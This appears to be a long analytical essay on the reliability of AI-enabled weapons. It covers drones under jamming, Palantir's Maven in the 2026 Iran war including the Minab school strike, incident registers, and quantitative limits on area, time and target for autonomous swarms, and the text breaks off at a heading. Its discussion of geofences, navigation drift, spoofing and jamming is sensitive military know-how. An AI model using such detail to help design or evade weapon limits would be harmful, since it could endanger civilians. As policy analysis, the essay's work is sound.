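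How many drones have the guidance is also unclear. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built or contracted for that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military aimed for at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Her mid-2026 paper with Matt Mande calls target recognition and navigation assistance "already routine" in Ukraine but gives no count.

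### What jamming changes

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who steers by radio loses control of the drone over this last stretch, where accuracy matters most. A drone that locks onto its target from a kilometre away can cross the stretch without a signal. Jammers with large generators cover much wider areas and may cut the link before the pilot has found a target. VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, partly solves this by letting the pilot lock the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies on through the jammed zone. Ukrainian jamming also disrupts Ukrainian drones.

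These mechanisms could plausibly improve results under jamming, but the 70 to 80 per cent figure isn't broken down by type of jamming. Terminal guidance also lets a drone continue its attack when the pilot can't call it off. At 25 metres a second, a drone takes 12 seconds to cross 300 metres of jamming, and a civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time. If the tracking software switches from the marked vehicle to the car, the drone will attack a vehicle that nobody selected.

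The war has exposed weaknesses that peacetime requirements did not address. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its X2 reconnaissance drone, designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, used fixed radio frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming. Anduril has also admitted, as described earlier, that its Altius drones struggled with jamming early in the war. The company's answer to its critics includes no hit rate, and its admission does not establish how many drones jamming brought down or whether later versions have the same weakness.

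Makers' claims about moving targets need similar care. VGI-9 can supposedly strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, yet Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones can't hit moving trucks yet. The two claims may concern different systems or dates. Even if VGI-9 hit a vehicle at that speed in a demonstration, it could still miss often in combat.

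### Drones that search for themselves

There is much less evidence for drones that find and choose their own targets. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and FPV drones, but people operated them remotely. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes machine learning in both sides' drones as limited, with uses such as navigating without GPS and homing in on targets.

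CSIS says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. But later in the same paper, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, also says in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are deploying autonomous weapons there.

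Some of this disagreement is about definitions. The CSIS paper describes end-to-end autonomy as a drone receiving a goal, planning its route, finding the target and deciding how to strike. Harpy has met the American directive's looser test for decades but does not meet this definition, and the same could be true of V2U.

Even with an agreed definition, an outsider can rarely tell from a video or wreckage whether a person or the weapon picked the target. A drone may be able to search for targets on its own, but a pilot may still have been flying it during the attack. Investigators would need its settings, its flight log and evidence that it had no link to an operator or that the operator didn't use the link. A much-cited 2021 report discusses the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, but showing that the drone was there or had an autonomous mode would not establish that it chose a person and attacked.

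Ukrainian companies are working towards autonomous weapons. ZIR System sells a module that automatically detects targets from a kilometre away and recognises infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, among other things. Recognising a civilian car could help a drone spare it, although soldiers may be using the car. Air Force Times cites a Ukrainian drone maker who says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets. That may be tolerable for a cheap drone, but the figure doesn't measure how often the software marks something harmless as a target.

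### Software that proposes targets

US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The system combines intelligence from many sources but doesn't fly or fire anything. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it helped US forces identify priority targets and choose weapons. According to Air Force Times, Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

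A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Maven isn't an autonomous weapon if people approve every strike, but their approval can mean very little if they give it too quickly. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer approving 1,000 targets in that time would have 86 seconds for each. Many officers shared the work and prepared some of it beforehand, so that figure isn't the actual time spent per target. The actual time isn't public, and one would need it to judge how much their approval meant.

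Even the number of targets the software proposed is uncertain. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, while Air Force Times reports that it generated hundreds of strike coordinates and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Someone may have confused targets proposed with targets hit.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data reported in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. These figures are a reason not to use older versions of Maven without human checks. They can't be used as an error rate for the Iran strikes, because the software has changed, people reviewed its output, and a single accuracy percentage doesn't separate missed targets from false ones.

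Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, with no count of mistakes. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean at least 13 mistaken strikes. Known mistakes give only a minimum for the total, and nobody can calculate the error rate without checking the other strikes.

Lavender, the Israeli army's software in Gaza, belongs in the same group. Stop Killer Robots says that reports have connected military AI with serious harm to civilians, and links to +972 Magazine's report on Lavender. An error figure for such a program depends on who checked its list, how they chose the cases, and what evidence they accepted that a person was a lawful target. Without those details, the figure can't be compared with Maven's 60 per cent or with a drone's hit rate.

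AI may also move from proposing actions to deciding on them. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though it warns against over-reliance on AI. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons to strike them. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could avoid the directive's review by moving the choice of target from the missile to a server.

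### The school in Minab

On 28 February two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts exceed 170. The missiles flew to coordinates that people had given them. A preliminary military investigation found that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, The New York Times (2026) reported in March.

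The school stood on land that was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images show walls separating the two by 2017 and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

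Targeting officials reportedly used images that were seven years old and didn't show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the image was older than reported or people failed to recognise what was in it. These errors need different remedies. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

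Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed to it. According to their fuller account in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours, and some of them expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose staff had been cut, reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

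In these accounts, the database had wrongly labeled the school a barracks years earlier, and people took the absence of a warning to mean that the site had been checked. The accounts don't describe an AI system making the original mistake. The later addition of a check on the age of sources suggests that the earlier version of Maven did this poorly or not at all. If it didn't check, the absence of a warning was no evidence about the site. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify such failures.

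There is therefore good evidence that outdated data were a cause, but the claim that AI contributed rests on anonymous officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry. To confirm that claim, investigators would have to show what Maven displayed for this site, who looked at it and for how long, and why a slower review would probably have caught the error. A slower review might not have caught it, because the analysts' remarks would still have been in the other system.

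Responsibility doesn't depend on settling this. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete in the autumn, but officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that there was still no official explanation of the causes.

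### Why combat rarely yields a reliability figure

Calculating a weapon's failure rate requires a count of its failures and a count of its opportunities to fail. Many reports from wars describe failures, but few count the opportunities. Reports of hits usually leave out the number of launches. A rate of civilian harm would require the number of harmless people and vehicles that the weapon could have attacked but didn't, which hardly anyone records.

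Surviving records also overrepresent successes. A unit might launch 1,000 drones and score 200 hits, but keep video of 180 hits and only 45 misses, because jamming cut the picture on many of the others or nobody saved the file. The videos would then show a hit rate of 80 per cent when the true rate was 20. Makers have a commercial reason to publish their best clips, and armies have reason to hide failures that could help the enemy learn which jammers work.

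Software updates make combat records weaker evidence of dependability, just as they do trial results. Ukrainian engineers often retrain recognition software to keep up with new decoys and camouflage, so a yearly average of its performance would combine results from several versions of the software against several generations of Russian countermeasures.

Combat reports are much better at showing that a kind of failure can happen than at showing how often it does. One well-documented case, such as Minab, is enough to show that an old database error can go uncorrected despite a precise missile and a large software system, but it can't show how often that happens.

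### What an incident register would have to record

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has at least two entries on the Minab strike, with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack, and OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) covers the school again as part of the first day's strikes. Anyone counting entries would count the school twice and treat as settled a causal claim that investigators haven't published. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

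A register meant to support reliability claims would need more:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| One identifier per event, with all reports attached | Prevents double counting |
| Weapon, software version and mode | Keeps old results apart from new ones |
| Who or what selected the target, and how long a person had to review it | Separates guidance, search and proposal |
| Sources and dates of the target data | Would have exposed the old record at Minab |
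| Jamming, weather, link and surroundings | Shows where the result applies |
| Intended target, object hit, harm, and how anyone established them | Separates misses from wrong choices |
| Cause, marked as alleged, suspected or established | Lets investigators correct early accounts |
| Near misses, aborted attacks and uneventful uses | Supplies the denominator |

The last row is the hardest to fill. The repository proposed in the Senate's draft defence act would leave out uses without incident, so it couldn't be used to calculate a rate. Drones could log most of these uses automatically and transmit a short record before impact, unless jamming prevents it. For the rest, units could at least check the number of drones launched against the number accounted for.

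Armies would not publish all of this, since a list of failures by jamming frequency would help the enemy. A reasonable compromise would be a confidential register that independent testers could consult, with totals published and case reports released later. It would also need deadlines that officials can't postpone. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, but those 30 days would not start while the report remained "all but complete", which could be a long time. A deadline that runs from the date of the strike would avoid this.

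## Limits on place, time, target and civilian presence

Combat records rarely provide a usable false-alarm rate, so commanders often have to lower the risk by restricting where, when and against what an autonomous weapon may attack. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the peace-research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe three ways to control these weapons. Armies can limit the weapon itself (its targets, area, duration and effects), control its surroundings, or keep a person able to intervene. They expect most situations to need all three. If an enemy jams the radio link, a person may be unable to intervene, and the army then depends on the other two.

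### How each limit reduces mistakes

Suppose a swarm of armed drones correctly identifies 95 per cent of the military vehicles in its area, mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for military ones, and attacks every vehicle it identifies as military. If the area contains 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, the swarm attacks an average of 47.5 military vehicles and 0.5 civilian ones, so about 1 per cent of its attacks are wrong. If there are 5,000 civilian vehicles instead, it still attacks an average of 47.5 military vehicles but also 50 civilian ones, so about 51 per cent of its attacks are wrong. These figures are invented, but the radar-hunting munition described earlier shows the same pattern.

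If the swarm examines each vehicle once, the expected number of wrong attacks is

*f*(*dA* + *rt*)

where *f* is the false-alarm rate, *d* the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at launch, *A* the area in square kilometres, *r* the number of civilian vehicles that arrive per hour, and *t* the length of the mission in hours.

A smaller area reduces *A*. Suppose the 50 military vehicles are in an assembly area of 10 square kilometres, within a district of 100 square kilometres that has 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. A search of the whole district covers 500 civilian vehicles and produces about 5 wrong attacks. A search of the assembly area covers 50 civilian vehicles, produces about 0.5 wrong attacks, and still includes every military vehicle. But if the military vehicles were spread evenly across the district, a smaller area would reduce correct and wrong attacks in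 the same proportion. An area limit is therefore most useful when someone already knows roughly where the targets are.

A shorter mission reduces *t*. If 100 civilian vehicles an hour drive into the assembly area, the drones encounter 250 in all during a two-hour mission and make 2.5 wrong attacks on average. In a 15-minute mission, they encounter 75 and make 0.75. More time also gives the drones more chances to misjudge the same car. Ten looks, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, give a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because software that judges a car correctly once will usually do so again.

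Restricting the type of target mainly reduces *f*, since fewer civilian vehicles look like tanks than like lorries. It also helps keep use lawful, because a tank is a military objective by its nature and a lorry may not be. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that a description based on technical characteristics can't reflect changes in legal protection. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but they look much the same to a sensor as they did before, and removing civilians from the area doesn't make these soldiers any safer.

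Civilian separation (using the weapon only where civilians are absent or kept out) reduces *d* and *r*. None of these measures protects people standing beside a correctly chosen target, so commanders also have to limit the size and number of warheads.

### A swarm that sometimes strays

Suppose that 2 per cent of the swarm's missions stray from the place with 50 civilian vehicles into the place with 5,000. Stray missions add 0.02 × 50, or 1 expected wrong attack per mission launched, while the other 98 per cent add 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49. The stray missions therefore cause about two-thirds of all expected wrong attacks.

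| Swarm mission | Military vehicles hit | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of missions stray | 47.5 | 1.49 |
| Same, but at most 20 attacks per mission | 19.6 | 0.41 |
| Only 1 mission in 1,000 strays | 47.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 per cent stray, but the swarm attacks only tanks | 19.0 | 0.015 |

The tank row assumes that 20 of the 50 military vehicles are tanks and that the narrower description cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000. The improvement is very large, but it depends entirely on that false-alarm rate, which testers would have to establish.

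The cap on attacks reduces mistakes by a larger proportion than it reduces hits. To hit 47.5 vehicles under the cap, the army would need about 2.4 missions and would make about 1 wrong attack, compared with 1.49 without the cap. A swarm that has strayed can do much less damage before it reaches its limit, although the cap doesn't make the drones better at recognising vehicles.

Trials of the recognition software can't show how often the swarm strays outside its boundary, so the boundary needs its own dependability evidence. If the swarm strayed on 2 per cent of missions, testers who flew 30 complete missions would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no stray. They might then report that only 1 per cent of attacks were wrong, and miss the failure that causes most of the harm. By the formula for failure-free tests given earlier, ruling out a 2 per cent stray rate at 95 per cent confidence takes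 149 missions without a stray, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. These flights need realistic jamming but no warheads or target vehicles, so they are much cheaper than full attack trials.

Testers should also count missions and not drones, because one wrong coordinate sent to all 20 drones would misdirect the whole swarm.

### How weapons keep to a boundary

A geofence is a boundary set in software that a weapon must not cross or attack beyond. The software compares the weapon's estimated position with a stored map, and it fails if either is wrong. The kind of run-time monitor described earlier can turn the weapon back before it reaches the boundary, but it usually relies on the same position estimate.

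Satellite navigation is typically accurate to within several metres. Its signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. The receiver can detect that it has lost the signal, and the software can then switch to another method or end the mission. Spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false signals, is more dangerous because the receiver may report a wrong position without warning.

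Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so a jammer can't disrupt it. Instruments on board measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer uses these measurements to work out how far the weapon has moved. But small measurement errors build up. Over the first several minutes, a constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of gravity, makes the position wrong by 450 metres after five minutes and 1.8 kilometres after ten. More accurate instruments drift far less, but they may cost more than the rest of a cheap drone.

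Software can combine the two methods and reject satellite positions that differ too much from the inertial estimate, which catches sudden jumps. An enemy who moves the false position slowly may keep it within the permitted difference, which has to grow as the inertial estimate gets worse. Planners therefore have to set the fence back from civilians by at least the permitted difference. If the 10-square-kilometre assembly area is square, its sides are about 3.2 kilometres long, so a margin of 450 metres on every side leaves about half the area usable, and a margin of 1.8 kilometres leaves none. With cheap instruments and heavy jamming, a ten-minute search of that area would be too long.

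Terrain matching corrects the drift without satellites. The weapon measures the height of the ground and compares the profile with a stored map, or compares camera images with earlier photographs. There is nothing to match over open water, and very little over flat desert. Snow, smoke and destroyed buildings can also make the camera's view too different from the photographs to match.

A timer limits where a weapon can go less precisely than a geofence does, but it works without knowing the weapon's position. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and shuts down after ten minutes can travel at most 30 kilometres in still air, or 36 with a tailwind of 10 metres a second. It therefore cannot reach a town 50 kilometres from the launch point, even if its navigation fails. Loading only enough fuel for ten minutes has the same effect even if the timer fails. Engineers need far less evidence to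 show that these limits work than to show that a geofence does, but neither limit protects a village next to the search area.

Errors in the map are harder to detect in flight. Boulanin and colleagues suggest programming no-strike areas around schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. But the American targeting database still listed the school in Minab as a military facility, so a no-strike map made from that database would have left the school unprotected even if a drone had followed the map perfectly.

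Software that checks the mission plan has the same weakness. Arkin's *A Roboticist's Perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on software that checks undersea vehicles' plans so that the vehicles avoid off-limits regions while they search. This helps against a badly planned route, but satellite signals don't reach far under water, and a submerged vehicle that follows a correct plan can still drift into a forbidden region.

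### Exclusion zones and kill boxes

Even a perfect geofence controls only where the weapon goes. If 5,000 people drive out of a besieged town and through the search area, the swarm is in the dangerous setting even though it never left its area. The 2 per cent in the earlier example therefore has to cover both the chance that the swarm leaves its area and the chance that civilians enter it.

Militaries can declare an exclusion zone, an area that they warn civilians to stay out of. Boulanin and colleagues describe such zones at sea and in the air, and barriers with warning signs or voice warnings on land. Air-defence units already use radar and radio to keep civilian traffic away. A warning works only if it reaches people and they can leave. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and signs around landmines ultimately did not protect civilians.

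A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination with the local commander. Militaries use kill boxes to speed up attacks and keep friendly forces from hitting one another. Despite the name, a kill box may contain whole villages. An army that used one unchanged as a weapon's search area would have good reason to believe that its own troops were absent, but no reason to assume that civilians were absent too.

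However planners define the area, their information about it goes out of date. If civilian vehicles enter an otherwise empty zone at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 5 per cent during a half-hour mission, 18 per cent during two hours and 91 per cent during a day. Real arrivals are rarely that random. People flee in groups when shelling gets worse, which may also be when a commander most wants to launch.

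A person could supervise the weapon and call off its attack. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from two robotics researchers, Murphy and Burke, that safely overseeing robotic vehicles takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Twenty drones with one payload each would need 41 people. Drones that fly themselves can probably manage with fewer, but no army will want a swarm that needs two supervisors per drone. Watching the area is more practical than watching every drone, since one aircraft with a good camera may be able to spot an approaching convoy. This also requires either a working link to the swarm or drones that stop attacking when they no longer receive permission to continue.

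### From the open sea to the city

Settings differ in how many civilians are present and how well an army can see and control who enters. Boulanin and colleagues judge a setting by how predictable, observable and controllable it is, and by how much an enemy can interfere.

The open sea is the easiest setting for a weapon that searches on its own. Ships are few and slow compared with cars, and an aircraft can watch a large area. A contributor to The Cipher Brief's *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence* argues that forces could already use autonomous weapons lawfully against warships and submarines where there are clearly no civilians. This seems right for a remote area that somebody is watching, but it would not be right for a busy strait, where ferries, fishing boats or the neutral frigate from the earlier safety argument could appear. Navigation drift is harder to correct at sea because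 there is no terrain to match, but an error of 2 kilometres matters much less when the nearest harbour is 200 kilometres away.

The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is a strip about 4 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long, with fences and minefields along it. A sentry gun on a fixed mount can attack only the area within its range, but that area may still contain civilians. Farmers live in a village in the southern half of the zone, and North Koreans occasionally cross on foot to defect. A gun that fired at every moving person would eventually kill one of them, even if its sensors were excellent. Boulanin and colleagues report that sentry weapons in service pass a detected target to a person, who decides whether to fire. That person has time to decide because somebody on foot takes minutes to cross the zone.

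Air defence often leaves no such time. Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that it is still an easier case because these weapons are usually fixed in place, fire at objects, and work within tight parameters in structured surroundings. Airliners fly known routes and answer radio queries. Some targets also behave in ways that no civilian aircraft can. A missile approaching a ship at 700 metres a second is moving nearly three times as fast as an airliner, so speed alone distinguishes it. Speed is much less help with the many cruise missiles that fly about as fast as a jet, which may have contributed when people aboard the USS Gettysburg mistook a returning F/A-18 for a cruise missile. Using a short-range gun that fires only at fast, incoming objects therefore requires much less evidence about civilians than using a long-range battery that covers a country's airspace.

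Evacuating civilians from the front line removes most of the danger of wrong attacks, but some people stay. About 30,000 people lived in Avdiivka in eastern Ukraine before the invasion of 2022. Ukrainian officials estimated that roughly a thousand remained when Russian forces took the town in February 2024, despite months of appeals to leave. If the 5,000 civilian vehicles in the swarm example dropped in the same proportion, to about 170, the share of wrong attacks would fall from 51 to about 3 per cent.

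An average over the whole population is a poor guide to who is at risk. People who stay when a town empties are often old or ill and have no car, so a drone that targets vehicles would seldom encounter them and would be more likely to encounter the volunteers who drive in to deliver food and bring people out. A drone that targets people would have far more chances to attack the residents. Many residents shelter in cellars, where no surveillance drone can count them and where a correctly aimed attack on a gun in the yard may kill them. Before treating the town as clear, an army would need to ask local officials and aid workers who is left.

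Autonomous weapons are harder to use safely in a functioning city, where there are thousands of civilian vehicles, people move constantly, and soldiers and residents may use the same buildings. Small navigation errors also matter more, because a drone that is 200 metres off course may be over a hospital, whereas at sea it would still be over water.

### Proposals to limit autonomous weapons by setting

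The ICRC's proposals have become firmer. In 2021 it called for limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and on the situations of use, "such as" restricting weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. It also called for effective supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* makes the same recommendations and also calls for ruling out weapons that target people. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) replaced "such as" with "namely", which makes the absence of civilians a requirement rather than an example. A shorter appeal from June, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, mentions only limits on "situations" and stresses that the aim isn't to ban every autonomous weapon.

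Taken literally, the March rule would exclude almost all land, because the law counts anything that isn't a military objective as a civilian object, including houses, orchards and footbridges. Boulanin and colleagues suggest a more workable rule that would exclude only areas containing civilian objects the weapon could mistake for a target. A farmhouse doesn't resemble a tank, so it need not rule out an attack on a tank a kilometre away. If the tank stood in the farmyard, the commander would have to decide whether the expected damage to the farm was excessive, and an autonomous weapon that is out of contact can't refer that decision to the commander.

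Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, considers today's level of civilian deaths unacceptable and thinks machines might reduce it. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when identification is doubtful. He nevertheless wants to confine autonomous weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, fighting snipers and guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone. He calls the principle behind the narrow missions "bounded morality", meaning that the machine keeps to moral standards in the situations its designers prepared it for.

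Guarding a perimeter fits that idea well. Clearing rooms does so much less, because a room limits where and how long the weapon operates but may contain a family as well as a gunman. High-intensity wars also reach towns, where civilians live. Arkin's list therefore also needs a test of who is likely to be present, which seems hard to meet for room clearing.

CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, suggested similar limits on time and area, perhaps allowing use only underwater or in places without civilians. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. These roughly correspond to *t*, *A* and *f* in the formula above, which shows why they should be assessed together. A weapon with poor discernment may be acceptable for ten minutes over an empty sea, even if a much better one would be unacceptable for a day over a suburb. *Robots and Respect* argues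 that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, but also defends the intuition that something is still wrong with it. Tighter limits would not address that intuition, because it isn't about error rates.

Paul Scharre, Arkin, Stuart Russell and other experts who disagreed about these weapons published a joint roadmap, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019). They accepted that the weapons raise serious legal and moral problems and that AI could reduce harm to non-combatants. Their main proposal was a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions. Because this limits targets rather than places, nobody needs to establish who is in an area before applying it. But a swarm that attacks only vehicles could still attack thousands of the wrong ones.

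### When the fighting is in a city

Critics of restricting autonomous weapons to places without civilians can point out that armies fight over cities, so soldiers would lack these weapons when they need them most. The objection has some merit, because where jamming cuts the pilot's link, a drone that could search a street by itself might save troops from doing so.

However, the restriction mainly rules out weapons that search city streets for ground targets while out of contact. A pilot can still choose a target in a city and leave the final approach to the drone's guidance, because that weapon is semi-autonomous. A supervised gun can still shoot down missiles aimed at the city, if its crew accounts for falling debris. The swarm example suggests that a weapon searching the streets out of contact would make about as many wrong attacks as right ones unless its false-alarm rate were far below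 1 per cent. Cutting the rate to 1 in 10,000 would reduce wrong attacks to about 1 per cent of the total, even among 5,000 civilian vehicles. An army that could demonstrate that rate in city conditions would have a reasonable case for an exception, subject to the usual judgement about each attack.

Commanders may also abandon the restriction once the war goes badly. *Security concerns and possible arms control approaches* (Scharre, 2017) finds that complicated rules that allow a weapon in some wartime circumstances but not others have worked less well than simple ones. Scharre's examples are the 1907 rules on bombing undefended cities and on submarine warfare, and later rules on landmines. Bans on nuclear weapons in particular places, such as Antarctica and the seabed, have worked better, but armies had little use for nuclear weapons there. Scharre adds that outsiders can't see a difference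 that exists only in software.

Physical limits on a weapon are harder to change than limits set in software, which is a good reason to prefer them. A commander under pressure can redraw a geofence in a minute, but can't easily put a fixed gun on wheels or fit a larger fuel tank to a short-range drone. Physical limits are also easier for others to inspect. However, they are coarse. An army can still carry a short-range drone to the edge of a city and launch it there.

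### When the enemy knows the boundary

An enemy who learns the boundary of the area where the weapon may attack can park its vehicles just outside it. If the weapon may not attack near civilians, the enemy can move its vehicles into a village or force civilians into the search area. The more consistently the weapon stays within its limits, the more reliably these tactics will work.

A commander can make it harder for enemy vehicles to stay outside the boundary by changing it between missions and keeping it secret. Secrecy conflicts with warning civilians, but the army can do both by announcing a large exclusion zone and searching only a smaller, changing part of it. Vehicles that leave the area to escape the swarm give up the position they were holding, which may be what the commander wanted. The boundary restricts only the swarm, so a pilot or an artillery crew can still attack vehicles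 parked outside it.

The objection that an enemy could use civilians as shields is harder to answer. Doing so is unlawful, but the enemy's violation doesn't release the attacker from the duty to spare civilians. Every army that follows the law faces this problem with every weapon, so it isn't specific to limits on autonomous ones. The limits do make shielding easier if a swarm automatically breaks off whenever a civilian appears, because a single civilian car would then protect a whole column of tanks. A better design would pause the attack and pass the decision to a person if there is a communications link. Without a link, the army should accept the lost attack, since it can't tell whether a civilian was sent as a shield or is a real refugee.

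### People who remain inside the zone

The objection with the firmest legal basis is that an exclusion zone doesn't make the people inside it lawful targets. Someone who ignores a warning, never hears it or is too ill to leave is still a civilian. Boulanin and colleagues state that controls on the environment do not relieve users of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. A zone may make its users careless. Officers who have told everyone to leave may begin to treat anyone who moves as an enemy, and engineers may decide that a weapon for such a place doesn't need good recognition software.

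Supporters of separation can accept all of this. A zone helps the army estimate how many civilians the weapon is likely to meet, but it doesn't change whom the army may attack. The weapon must still look for a specific kind of military target and attack only that. In the swarm example, a zone that reduces 5,000 civilian vehicles to 50 cuts the wrong attacks from 50 to 0.5 only because the drones still spare 99 civilian vehicles out of 100. If they attacked every vehicle there, they would destroy all 50 civilian vehicles, and half of their attacks would be wrong.

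## Whether autonomous weapons make conflict faster and more destructive

Limits on place, time and target can reduce the number of wrong attacks, but the total harm also depends on how the other side responds. A drone that sinks the wrong patrol boat may kill ten people. If the boat's navy retaliates and a war follows, the same mistake could kill thousands. Escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, is accidental when it starts with something nobody intended, such as the attack on the wrong boat. It is inadvertent when a government acts deliberately but doesn't realise its rival will see the act as a step towards war.

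Critics argue that autonomous weapons make escalation more likely because they can act too fast for people to stop them and because opposing systems may react to each other. They also expect governments to start fights more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, and attackers to launch cheap weapons in very large numbers. Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) concludes that these weapons are "bound to foment an arms race" and will make crises less stable. Its argument relies on comparisons with the Cold War and with the use of remotely controlled systems. Such comparisons are reasonable because there has been no war between two largely autonomous forces, but they cannot establish that an arms race is certain.

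### Attacks that outrun the people in charge

The damage a faulty weapon does before anyone stops it depends on how often it attacks and how long people take to notice the fault, decide what to do and get an order through. If a swarm makes two wrong attacks a minute and its controllers need 15 minutes to stop it, it will make 30 wrong attacks. A cap on the number of attacks per mission, like the one in the earlier swarm example, limits the damage even when the controllers are too slow.

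Speed isn't always dangerous. A gun that automatically shoots down a missile can save its ship without attacking anything in enemy territory. The ship's government still has time to decide whether to retaliate, and less reason to if the ship is undamaged. The danger is greater when the weapon can also strike back or attack a new kind of target without a human decision.

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, explored this with a wargame, in which people play the parties to an imaginary conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This can make a threat more believable, because a government that has handed over the decision can't easily back down, but it also makes a mistake harder to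 stop. The researchers call their study exploratory. One game can show that such escalation may happen, but without a matching game that used slower systems, we can't tell how much of it was due to speed.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also says that future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast in a chapter on the future of targeting, and it doesn't exempt any weapon from the tests and reviews in Directive 3000.09. The doctrine states that automation doesn't replace human thinking and that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide those guidelines.

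The argument that a country must automate because its adversaries are doing so can reinforce itself. If American forces automate because they expect China to, Chinese planners have the same reason to automate, and both countries may end up with less time to think than either wanted. The argument is strong for missile defence, because defenders must act before the missile arrives, but weaker for attacks on a bridge, because the attacker can take an hour to decide without losing the target.

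### When two systems react to each other

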